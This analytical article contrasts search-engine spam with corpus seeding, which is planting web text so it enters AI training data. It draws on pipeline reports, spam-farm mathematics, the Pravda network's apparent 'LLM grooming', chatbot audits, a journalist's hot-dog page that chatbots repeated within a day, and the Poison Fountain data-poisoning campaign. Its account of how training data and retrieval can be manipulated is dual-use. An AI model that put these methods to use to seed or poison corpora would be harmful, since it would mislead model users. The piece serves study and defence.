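# How search spammers' need for top ranking differs from corpus seeders' need for inclusion

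## How search engines and training corpora select web pages

Search spam is creating pages or links that give a web page a higher search ranking than it deserves. Corpus seeding is publishing text on the web so that AI developers collect it as training data and it changes what a model says or does. A page, or part of a page, that someone plants for this purpose is a seeded document. Both practices work because search companies and AI developers automatically gather text from a web where almost anyone can publish. Search engineers have more than two decades of experience fighting spam. How much of it can be reused to protect training data depends largely on what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it.

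### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google, in its guide for site owners, divides its search engine's work into crawling, indexing and serving results, and warns that not every page gets through each stage. Crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, find most new addresses by following links from pages they have already fetched, though site owners can also submit lists. They skip pages that an owner has closed to them or that require a login. During indexing, the engine analyses a page's text, titles and images and stores the result in a very large database called the index. It also groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one as the canonical page, the version it may show to users. Poor content can keep a page out of the index, and Google does not guarantee inclusion for any page.

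A page gains little from being in a search engine's index alone. The engine finds and ranks matching pages only when a user enters a query, and Google warns site owners that an indexed page may not appear in the results.

The classic account of that ordering comes from two Stanford computer scientists, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a paper of 2005. A search engine, they explain, combines two scores. Relevance measures how well a page's text matches the query, and engines of that period computed it with variations on a formula called TFIDF:

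TFIDF(p, q) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)

The sum runs over every term t that page p shares with query q. TF, the term frequency, is the term's share of the words on the page. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger when fewer documents contain the term. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its TF is 0.2. If 4 documents in a collection of 40 contain it, its IDF in the simplified version is 10, so the word adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the page's score. The other score, importance, does not depend on the query. Engines infer it mostly from links. PageRank, the best-known method, rates a page as important if other important pages link to it.

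Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use these two scores to define spam as the result of any deliberate action meant to give a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", considering the page's true value. In their example, a major search engine ranked a page from techdictionary.com second for the query "Kaiser pharmacy", higher than its value justified. The site held a few lines of useful definitions and thousands of pages that repeated the same content and linked to dozens of others, probably as a link farm to raise the ranking of pages elsewhere.

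Google still treats prominence as the spammer's goal. Its current policy describes spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy now also names attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google published that clarification on 15 May 2026 and added no new rules. A seeded document fits Google's definition poorly because it can reach a training corpus with the ranking it deserves, even if that is no ranking at all.

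### Extracting, filtering and sampling

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text with hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers build this corpus by running crawled pages through a curation pipeline, a series of programs that extract the text, filter it, remove duplicates and draw a sample.

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit public archive of the web. Common Crawl describes each monthly crawl as a sample of the web that it tries to keep representative and diverse. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl gives a similar size for October, 2.16 billion pages.

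*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the later steps in unusual detail. The developers started with 104 of these crawls, ending in December 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the text from the HTML, then used rules to discard documents that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or contained common spam phrases. A language classifier removed documents that were not in English. These steps left 38.8 billion documents.

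A crawler that returns to a site month after month stores the same text repeatedly, and exact duplicates alone made up 67 percent of the pool. The developers deleted them, then looked for near-copies using MinHash, a technique that reduces each document to a short fingerprint so that a computer can find similar documents without comparing every pair in full. They kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across the collection, such as standard headers and footers, and were left with 9.7 billion documents.

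In the sampling stage, the developers decided how often, if at all, the model would train on each document. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. Another, trained to distinguish well-answered questions and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, scored their quality. The developers then divided each topic into twenty quality bands. They trained many very small models on different mixtures to find which proportions of topics worked best. Within a topic, they favoured the top bands. In the report's example, they dropped the lowest 40 percent of the text and included the best 5 percent seven times. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, which supply 76 percent of its 5.93 trillion tokens. Academic papers, code and mathematics make up nearly all the rest.

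Other developers arrange the stages differently. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, describe a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan for which they deleted exact copies early, after a language filter but before the blocklist, the rules and the quality filter. They also removed documents that say the same thing in the same template with different particulars, like salary calculators for one state after another, which MinHash tends to miss. Their sampler gives each surviving document a weight,

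s = 0.6q + 0.4d

where q measures the value of the content and d rewards documents unlike their neighbours, and a further formula sharpens the advantage of high scorers. *OPEN-1B* (2026) did far less. Its developers relied on the filtering in corpora that others had released, drew documents at random according to each source's share of the mix, joined them end to end and sliced the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. No document came up twice, and about a tenth of each source went unread because the training budget ran out first.

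None of these procedures amounts to a check on whether a page is true. Li and colleagues say their quality filter rejects documents mainly for faults of form, such as garbled text and broken sentences, and much less for factual errors or poor opinions. Search engines don't verify every page either, but their ranking stage can place a dubious page far below better ones.

### Scarce places and shared places

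Spammers compete with honest sites and with one another, and only one page can rank first for any query. When a spam page enters a ten-place results page at third, every page below it moves down by one and the tenth drops off. The owner of the displaced page loses visitors and has a reason to complain or to start a campaign in response.

Adding a document to a training corpus has almost no effect on the other documents' chances of selection. If a developer samples documents in proportion to weight from a pool with total weight W, a new document of weight w lowers every other document's chance by the fraction w / (W + w). Li and colleagues had 6.4 billion documents left after removing duplicates. In a pool of that size, a new document of average weight would lower each of the others' chances by about one part in 6.4 billion. The Olmo 3 figures are similar, with an average web document accounting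 for about 1,400 tokens, including repeats, or about one four-billionth of the mix. Site owners could not notice so small a loss and would have no reason to care about it.

Search spammers need a top ranking and corpus seeders need only inclusion, but the difference is one of degree. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, observe that standard pipelines treat documents as independent units, which supports the distinction, but also that quality selection is "a ranking problem". When a developer with a fixed token budget keeps only the top bands of a quality score, documents compete for inclusion. A seeded document can get in by scoring just above a threshold that billions of other pages jointly set, whereas a search spammer has to outrank particular pages, and coming fortieth is about the same as failing. Near-copies are the exception, since a pipeline that keeps one document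 per cluster makes them compete for a single place.

Links also matter less for selecting training text than for ranking search results. Badoni and colleagues found no gain from selecting training documents by a PageRank-like score, and they cite an earlier project with the same result. A page that nobody links to has little chance of ranking well in a competitive search, but it may be acceptable as training text.

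A document included in one corpus can also end up in others. The OPEN-1B developers drew on two large public collections, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and did not remove near-duplicates that appeared in both. A document that enters a popular public corpus may therefore be used to train several models, and may enter one model's training data through more than one collection.

The search industry distinguished inclusion from ranking early, when engines began to sell both. In a letter, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2002) defined paid placement as payment for a higher rank and paid inclusion as payment for entry to the index. They thought paid inclusion could benefit consumers if it did not distort the rankings. The engines insisted that paid inclusion did not improve a page's rank, as ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 2* reported, but the FTC still wanted them to disclose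 it.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina weigh the harms similarly. They consider worse search results the primary consequence of spam. The secondary one is an index filled with useless pages, which makes every query take more resources to process. They estimated that 10 to 15 percent of web content was spam, based on samples from 2002 and 2003 in which the share ranged from 6.9 percent of pages to 18 percent of sites. If a search engine has a good ranking formula, most of that spam just takes up storage, because hardly anyone reads it.

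In a training corpus, the swollen collection becomes the main harm. The 2002 view of entry as fairly harmless relied on a later ranking stage that could leave useless pages unread, and training has no such stage. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of text the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual tokens more likely. Every document in the batch contributes to the adjustment, whether or not a user ever asks about its subject. One page among billions will usually contribute too little to matter, so a seeder may still need many pages, but they don't have to outrank any others.

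Commercial interest in being included in training data is already public. In Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025), a staff member wrote that presence in AI training data is as vital to businesses as search rankings once were. His employer is a main supplier of such data. He opens with an anecdote about a customer who found his motorcycle repair business through ChatGPT, but this does not establish that training was the cause, because a chatbot can also fetch web pages as it answers (retrieval).

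The two goals also differ in timing. A spam page can start attracting visitors once a search engine has crawled, indexed and ranked it, and it stops when the engine lowers its rank. A seeded page may take a year or more to reach a finished model. The newest web pages in Olmo 3's training data dated from December 2024, and the report on the finished models is dated December 2025. But a page can also remain in training data long after its owner has taken it down, since the Meituan corpus goes back to crawls from 2013. Outsiders cannot easily check which pages were included unless the developer publishes the training mix, as the Olmo 3 team did.

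| | Search spam | Corpus seeding |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | A high position for chosen queries | Inclusion in the text a model learns from |
| Who competes | Every page that matches the query, rival spam included | Few direct rivals; the document must clear filters and sampling, and near-copies compete with each other |
| When the effect appears | Once the engine has crawled, indexed and ranked the page | After a developer has built the corpus, trained a model and put it into use |
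| Who sees it | Anyone who enters the query, including the engine's own staff | Users of the model, who see its answers and usually no trace of the page |

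## Working out whether a campaign wants readers, chatbot citations or a place in training data

Someone who finds several thousand suspicious pages can read them and trace their links, but has to infer what their owner wants. The owner may want visitors from search results, as an ordinary search spammer does, or may want chatbots to fetch the pages and cite them in their answers. The owner may also want AI developers to collect the pages as training data, which is corpus seeding.

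A campaign's aim affects which countermeasures can work. In DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, point out that a chatbot company can block an offending site when its system fetches pages. Blocking has no effect on text that a model has already learned from, and the researchers regard a full and very expensive retraining as the only remedy.

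### Chatbot citations depend on ranking

A chatbot with web access sends queries to a search engine and adds text from a few of the top results to the model's input, alongside the user's question. Any other page can affect the answer only if the model learned from it in training.

Google explains in a May 2026 guide for site owners that its AI answers use the core Search ranking systems to retrieve pages from the ordinary index. A page can appear in an AI answer only if it is eligible to appear in ordinary results with a text snippet. The model also writes extra queries, which Google calls query fan-out. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds. A page can therefore reach the model by ranking well for a query the user didn't type. This gives spammers more queries to target than a plain search does, but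 each query still has only a few top places.

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on his own little-visited website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Gizmodo's reporter also found no search interest in the topic in Google's data, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

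The chatbots must have fetched Germain's page as they answered, because no developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day. Gizmodo nevertheless blames companies for scraping the web and feeding what they find into their models without vetting it, which better describes training.

What happened next also looks like a ranking contest. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that put her first, citing a later contest in Paris. The chatbot she was trying to influence kept naming Germain as champion. He thinks search engines gave his page more weight because a BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated its contents, though the BBC article called the claim false. This is one anecdote, and Germain could not remember which chatbot was involved. In a training corpus, the two pages would not have competed this way, because a developer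 could have included both.

By the time Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot-dog eating. In response to further questioning, ChatGPT described Germain's title as a joke or misinformation and linked to his page.

Companies also seek chatbot citations to make money. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's own blog post about 44 percent of the time. In those posts the company ranked itself first, ahead of ten competitors. A business like this wants its name to reach customers who are asking today, and has little reason to wait for the next model.

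### What Google's policy counts as spam

In May 2026, Google clarified its spam policy to cover such attempts explicitly. The earlier definition referred only to manipulating its systems "into ranking content highly", as Schwartz shows in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The new definition refers to prominence instead and gives high ranking only as an example. Google explains in *Latest documentation updates* that it wanted to make clear that the policies apply to all of Search.

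The policy doesn't mention training data. The closest passage concerns what Google calls scaled content abuse, the mass production of pages that offer users little or nothing. Its examples include copying feeds, translating them automatically and spreading the results over several sites to hide the scale. But the definition covers only pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings. Pages mass-produced purely for training crawlers would fall outside it, although Google reserves the right to act against any spam practice it detects. Google's guide to AI answers mentions in passing that its models use crawlable pages to "learn patterns" as well as to ground their responses, but it contains no rule against manipulating what the models learn.

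### The Pravda network's output and audience

The case most often cited as corpus seeding is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish nothing original. Software copies items from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates them and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages, organisations and politicians. These methods closely match Google's examples of scaled content abuse, whatever the network's purpose.

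The American Sunlight Project, in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), counted 97 distinct sites spread over 182 domains and subdomains. To estimate their output, the group's researchers picked ten sites at random and counted the articles that each posted in a 48-hour period in January or early February 2025. The counts ran from 3 on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one, with a mean of 213.4. Across the network that makes

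213.4 × 97 ≈ 20,700 articles in 48 hours

The researchers give a slightly lower product, 20,273, and convert it into more than 3.6 million articles a year. The true rate was probably higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined.

This figure is less precise than later reports suggest. The American Sunlight Project extrapolated it from ten sites over two days in early 2025, but *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) gave 3,600,000 as the number of articles published in 2024, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) repeated that total. The figure also includes many copies. For example, the project's researchers found the same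 English articles on the sites for North Korea and Syria. A curation pipeline that removes duplicates would keep only one copy of each, although translations into different languages would usually survive as separate documents.

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The American site received 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. If it was already publishing at its January rate, it posted more than fifty articles per visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its 12 working accounts on X had about 24 followers each. The sites have no search function, their pictures overlap, and scrolling often fails. The researchers contrast them with the site of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which is well designed and easy to use.

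From this they conclude that the most likely intended audience is search engines' crawlers and the programs that gather text for language models. They coined the term "LLM grooming" for attempts to make large language models (LLMs) more likely to reproduce a chosen narrative. They also offer two other explanations, and stress that all three could be true at once. The network may aim to saturate the web so that people eventually come across its stories, or to make a claim more believable by showing it to people in several places.

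There is strong evidence that the sites themselves are not aimed mainly at human readers, but weaker evidence that they are aimed at training data. The researchers count the network's search engine optimisation as a sign of LLM grooming, but optimisation helps a page rank, which matters for search visitors and chatbot citations and much less for selection into a corpus. They also argue from timing, because they date the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In a footnote, however, they date its founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

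The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. At a conference there, he said that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI", according to The Decoder. It is unclear whether he speaks for the Pravda network. Viginum, the French government agency that first exposed the network, says a Crimean IT company called TigerWeb administers it, as ITC.ua reported.

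Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor who has to report large numbers to a funder might well build a network like Pravda, with enormous output and no readers, without any theory of how language models learn.

### What two audits of chatbots measured

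If Pravda's operators want to influence chatbots, an obvious test is to ask the chatbots about the network's claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and employs Sadeghi and Blachez, published the best-known audit of this kind in March 2025. Its analysts took 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025 and put them to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers, declined to answer in another 18 percent of cases, and answered without repeating the claim in about 48 percent.

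Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). Such citations are good evidence of retrieval, and Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". The 33 percent figure is harder to interpret. Because Pravda only republishes, a chatbot that repeats one of its stories without a link could have taken it from RT or a Telegram channel, and could have either retrieved it while answering or learned it in training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* still cites the audit as evidence that Pravda's content has entered the training data of major chatbots, which NewsGuard's figures cannot establish.

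A later result also suggests that retrieval played a large part. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24 percent of the time, down from about 52 percent in March, counting refusals to answer as failures in both months. Developers can change what a chatbot fetches, or how it treats a doubtful source, much faster than they can gather new data and train a new model. The comparison is rough, though, because NewsGuard may have used different stories in the two months.

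Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit on 22 April 2025 and published it later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They wanted to know whether chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites because someone has groomed them, or because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They chose four chatbots connected to major search engines: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. From Manchester and from Bern, they put 13 prompts to each chatbot in four separate sessions:

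4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 sessions × 13 prompts = 416 answers

Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Another three covered broad claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked. The last five closely followed specific stories on Pravda sites, with names, figures or places so obscure that no one had debunked the stories.

Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8 percent), but used the link to support a false claim in only four of them. In most of the other 30, they warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but in about a third they presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports. In only one did they describe a Pravda site outright as a source of disinformation. Of the 34 references, 14 came in response to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 to the obscure prompts and none to the prompts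 about broad, well-covered claims.

Alyukov and colleagues see this pattern as support for the data-void explanation. They argue that if grooming had worked, references to Pravda would appear in responses to all kinds of prompts, but they appeared almost entirely where better sources were missing. A lack of better sources also explains why Germain's page succeeded.

The argument works well for citations but less well for training. A model that had absorbed a false story in training could repeat it without linking to anything, so a shortage of links is weak evidence about what the models had learned. In the study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, even though almost all the references to Pravda came from Copilot. The overall rate of answers supporting false claims, 5 percent, is better evidence against a large effect on these four chatbots by any route, though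 it rests on only 13 prompts.

Nobody can fully reconcile the 5 percent and 33 percent figures. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots than they did. The obscure prompts that Alyukov and colleagues tested show that how often Pravda turns up depends heavily on the question.

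Both audits mainly provide evidence about whether a campaign wants chatbot citations. Neither team separated what a model retrieved from the web from what it had learned in training. Doing so would require testing a model without web access or searching for memorised propaganda. Neither team measured human readership either; the evidence on that comes from traffic and subscriber figures. A poor result also cannot establish what the operators intended, since a campaign may aim at training data and fail. Alyukov and colleagues concede that someone could deliberately target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not the Western press has covered it.

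### Seeders who want to change the model itself

Some seeders announce their aim. Poison Fountain was launched in January 2026 to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted data meant to make their models work worse. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, its organisers ask website operators to steer crawlers towards such data, and were inspired by research on how little malicious text it takes to affect a model. Futurism reported that a source told The Register the members work for major US AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the project as part of a wider protest movement whose supporters hope to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading material.

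Saboteurs of this kind want a general loss of reliability, whereas a propagandist wants particular answers on particular subjects. Because they have no product to sell or story to spread, they would gain nothing from a high search ranking and do not need anyone to believe the text.

Other seeders hope to improve future models. They worry that a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines may become treacherous itself. Alexander Turner, who studies the question at Google DeepMind, called the effect still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

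Manifund's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, a funding proposal, aims to add fiction in which AI behaves well to training data. The applicant guesses that training sets contain about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaves in 70 percent of it. Balancing that would take another 400 million words, or about 4,000 books of 100,000 words each, which the applicant says a model can write for a few dollars apiece. These figures are guesses, and the plan assumes that developers would keep the books and that the balance of words is what matters. Unlike a search spammer, the applicant is trying to produce enough text to change a proportion, so none of the books has to find a reader.

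*Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve* is a website that helps visitors generate essays and stories about AI systems that care for animals and digital minds. Its stated purpose in publishing them on the web is to shape training data. In *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on another fiction project, the writer judges the stories far too repetitive for people to enjoy but not nearly repetitive enough for ideal training. The writer has also become more pessimistic about such fiction as an efficient method.

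### Signs that separate the goals

Most campaigners do not state their aims, so a defender has to work from indirect signs.

| Sign | Visitors from search | Chatbot citations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the pages | People can use them, and often buy something there | Text matters more than layout, but some owners still want clicks | Often tedious or useless to a human reader |
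| Choice of subject | Queries that many people enter | Questions that users ask now, especially where good sources are few | Possibly any subject, or none that matches a query |
| Effort spent on ranking | High | High, unless the topic has no competition | Little needed |
| Time before an effect | Once the page ranks | As little as a day | Often a year or more |

No single sign is conclusive. Huge volume, the feature of Pravda that impressed observers most, is also typical of search spam, and automation has made it easy for everyone. Poor site design may reflect incompetence rather than a lack of interest in readers. Timing is more reliable for ruling out training, because an effect that appears within a day of publication cannot come from it. If a model repeats a false claim months later without searching, that suggests it learned the claim in training, but the claim could have come from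 any site that carried the story.

The goals also overlap, because a public page is usually open to every kind of crawler. A company's list of the best products, with its own at the top, can attract customers from search, be cited by ChatGPT and later enter a training corpus without extra work. The American Sunlight Project warns that Pravda's articles are very likely to end up in language models whether or not the operators intend it.

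Links to Pravda sites already appear in places that serve several goals at once. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports them in Wikipedia articles, in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. A Wikipedia reference can send readers to a Pravda page and lend it some authority. Wikipedia is also a popular source of training text, so a Pravda claim that an editor copies into an article may reach a model even if the developer has blocked every Pravda site. DFRLab has also found tens of thousands of Pravda pages in Common Crawl, whether or not the operators intended them to end up there.

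## What a search spammer must do to reach the top results

A spammer who wants visitors from search has to get pages near the top of the results and keep them there. Most of the pages the spammer publishes may never need readers, because they exist only to raise the rank of a few others. Spammers build so many of these pages because of how link-based ranking calculates a page's score.

### Why a spam farm needs many pages

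PageRank gives every page on the web the same small static score. Each page then passes most of its score, usually 85 percent, to the pages it links to, in equal parts. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use this rule to analyse a spam farm, a group of pages under one spammer's control whose purpose is to lift a single target page. They write the total score of any group of pages as

PR(group) = static + in − out − sink

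The static term is the sum of the pages' static scores, so it grows with every page the spammer adds. The "in" term is the score gained through links from outside pages, such as a blog where the spammer has left a comment. The "out" term is the score lost through links to other people's pages, and the "sink" term is the score lost at pages that link to nothing. The spammer can raise the total by adding pages, getting more outside links, and reducing the two losses.

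Suppose that n supporting pages link only to the target and the target links only back to them. Let s be the static score of one page, c the share of its score that a page passes on, and λ the score that reaches the target from outside. The score b of each supporting page and the score t of the target are then

b = s + ct/n

t = s + λ + cnb

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = (λ + s + cns) / (1 − c²)

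With c = 0.85 and no outside links, 100 supporting pages give the target about 310 times the static score, while each supporting page has only 3.6 times the static score. With 1,000 supporting pages, the target gets about 3,070 times the static score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call this the "more is better" rule, and note that elaborate link patterns inside a farm do not raise the target's score any further. In *Link Spam Alliances*, they found that spammers who connect several farms can improve the ranking of every participant's target.

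Under the same equation, one outside link can add more to the target's score than 1,000 supporting pages. If the link brings the target 1,000 times the static score, the loop multiplies that to about 3,600 times. A spammer with a few links from respected sites can therefore outrank one with a much larger farm.

Corpus seeders gain little from supporting pages, because links to a seeded document do not increase its weight in training.

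### What 52 campaigns achieved

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) measured how spam campaigns performed in the market for counterfeit luxury goods. A fake of a $2,400 handbag sells for about $250 and can cost as little as $20 to make.

Every day from 13 November 2013 to 15 July 2014, the researchers sent Google 100 search terms for each of 16 brands or product groups and collected the top 100 results. They fetched the pages both as a search crawler and as an ordinary visitor to look for doorways, sites that show the crawler text about a popular product but show people a counterfeit store. They checked about 1,800 results by hand and found that the software had missed 21 doorways and wrongly flagged none.

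They counted 2.7 million poisoned results, meaning search results that led to such stores. These came from 27,000 doorway sites and led to 7,484 stores. The 2.7 million figure includes repeat appearances, so one page that stayed in the results for a month could contribute thirty or more. If the crawler missed no days, it collected about 39 million results in all, about 7 percent of them poisoned.

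To identify who ran the doorways, the researchers labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier on their HTML. On labelled pages not used in training, it picked the right campaign 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for random guessing. It attributed 58 percent of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns. Those campaigns ran only 11 percent of the stores, so a fairly small group of operators produced most of the visible spam.

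The researchers found no strong correlation between a campaign's number of doorways and its success. In searches for Beats by Dre headphones, a campaign they named MOONKIS poisoned results from the start of 2014 with 95 doorways. Two rivals, JSUS and NEWSORG, had 439 and 926.

| Campaign | Doorway sites | Most results in the top 100 on one day | Most results in the top 10 on one day | Highest estimated orders per day at sampled stores |
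|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEY | 1,980 | 1,943 | 172 | 5.8 |
| PHP?P= | 255 | 390 | 76 | 17.8 |
| VERA | 155 | 357 | 25 | 16.4 |
| MOONKIS | 95 | 645 | 170 | 25.3 |

KEY had about twenty times as many doorways as MOONKIS but only three times as many results at its peak, and almost the same number in the top ten. The order figures are a weaker basis for comparison because they come from a few stores per campaign and because KEY collapsed within weeks of the researchers' first test orders.

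These figures are consistent with the "more is better" rule, which compares farms that are otherwise alike. Most doorways in the study were hacked sites, and a hacked site keeps whatever reputation it had before the break-in. In the equation above, that reputation works like a large λ. The researchers also counted sites rather than pages. MOONKIS could hold 645 places with 95 sites only because one site can supply several results, so it may have had many more pages than its doorway count suggests.

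In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) followed a single campaign's network of hacked sites for nine months, after the owner of one site sent them a copy of the software that controlled the network. The network had fewer than 1,000 sites, yet it could raise rankings for thousands of search terms within 24 hours. Between April and June 2011, it seems to have been the main source of spam in Google's results for trending searches.

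Success was also temporary. For each counterfeit campaign, Wang and colleagues found the shortest run of days that contained at least 60 percent of its poisoned results. These runs averaged 51 days. The run for NEWSORG, which had 926 doorways, lasted 24 days, compared with 99 for MOONKIS and 156 for VERA.

### Whether only the first page pays

Spammers and search engineers usually assume that the top search results bring in nearly all the money. To test this, Wang and colleagues estimated sales from the stores' order numbers, which each store issued in sequence. If a researcher starts an order one Monday and receives number 1,200, then starts another a week later and receives 1,340, the store has issued 140 numbers in seven days, or 20 a day. The team created 1,408 test orders at 290 stores this way. The method gives an upper limit on sales, because stores issued the number before taking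 payment and some customers then left without paying.

In all four campaigns in the table, orders tended to rise and fall with the number of poisoned results. KEY's results dropped sharply in mid-December 2013 and its orders slowed soon afterwards. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the doorways, its warning labels had put customers off, or the operators had stopped work.

For most campaigns, the number of results in the top ten rose and fell with the number in the top 100, so the correlation between visibility and orders does not show which results produced the orders. The exception was MOONKIS, which had almost no results in the top ten during most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, while orders at its stores stayed high and steady. The researchers conclude that, in this case at least, Google would have had to push the results out of the top 100 to hurt the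 business.

The case is evidence that spam can make money without reaching the first page, but it covers one campaign for about a month. The researchers also tracked only 100 terms per brand or product group, so MOONKIS may have ranked on the first page for other queries. Such a sample can miss many doorway sites. The public visitor logs of a counterfeit Chanel store, run by a different campaign, listed 174 doorway sites that sent it visitors, but only 83 of them appeared in the researchers' search data.

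Lower positions were easier for spammers to get. At its worst, spam filled 23 percent of the top ten results for Beats by Dre and 37 percent of the top 100. For Louis Vuitton, the figures were 21 and 37 percent. Moncler was unusual in having almost as high a share of spam in the top ten (40 percent) as in the top 100 (42 percent).

Even a well-placed store needs a steady flow of visitors. The Chanel store received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and the researchers estimate that about one visit in 151 led to an order. At that rate, the store received about 620 orders in those two months, and a fall in rank would have immediately reduced its traffic.

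### How a rival raises the price of a place

Economists have modelled the contest for places as a game in which each site chooses how much to spend. In Berman and Katona (2013), *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, two sites compete for one unpaid link, and the search engine gives it to the site with the higher score:

score = q + αe + ε

Here q is the site's quality, e is its effort on optimisation that does nothing for quality, α is how well such effort works, and ε is random error in the engine's measurement. If the place is worth v to a site and effort costs e²/2, its expected payoff is

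payoff = v × P(its score is higher) − e²/2

A site's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its score and its rival's. When the rival adds a unit of effort, the site must add one too to keep the same chance, and each further unit takes more resources than the one before.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly competition can raise the cost of winning. Suppose two equally good sites compete for a place worth 100 to each, α is 1, and each site's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. If the rival makes no effort, a site's best choice is e = 4, which costs 8 and wins the place 68 percent of the time. If each site chooses its best response to the other, both settle at e = 5. Each then spends 12.5 and wins half the time, as often as if neither had spent anything. To win 68 percent of the time against a rival at e = 5, a site would need e = 9,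 which costs 40.5, about five times the original 8.

An earlier model, in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings* (Berman and Katona, 2010), gives an even harsher result. Sites see their starting scores before they spend, so no later error can let the lower bidder win. This makes the contest an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest wins. Two sites that start level and value the place equally will each spend half its value on average. Together they spend as much as the place is worth, so neither can expect a profit. A better site starts with a lead, but the lead is worth less when optimisation is more effective.

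Berman and Katona think this spending can sometimes help searchers. If the sites that people find most useful also earn the most from each visitor, they will outspend the others and correct some of the engine's errors. The 2010 paper gives fraudulent sites as the opposite case, since they are of little use to visitors but make high profits from them. The counterfeit stores fit that description, selling goods for up to twelve times what they cost to make. In the later model, the outlook for searchers also improves when sites can buy advertisements beside the results, because a weak site then gains less from winning the unpaid link. Both papers simplify a great deal, and the 2013 paper's stated limits include covering a single keyword and letting each site choose its effort only once.

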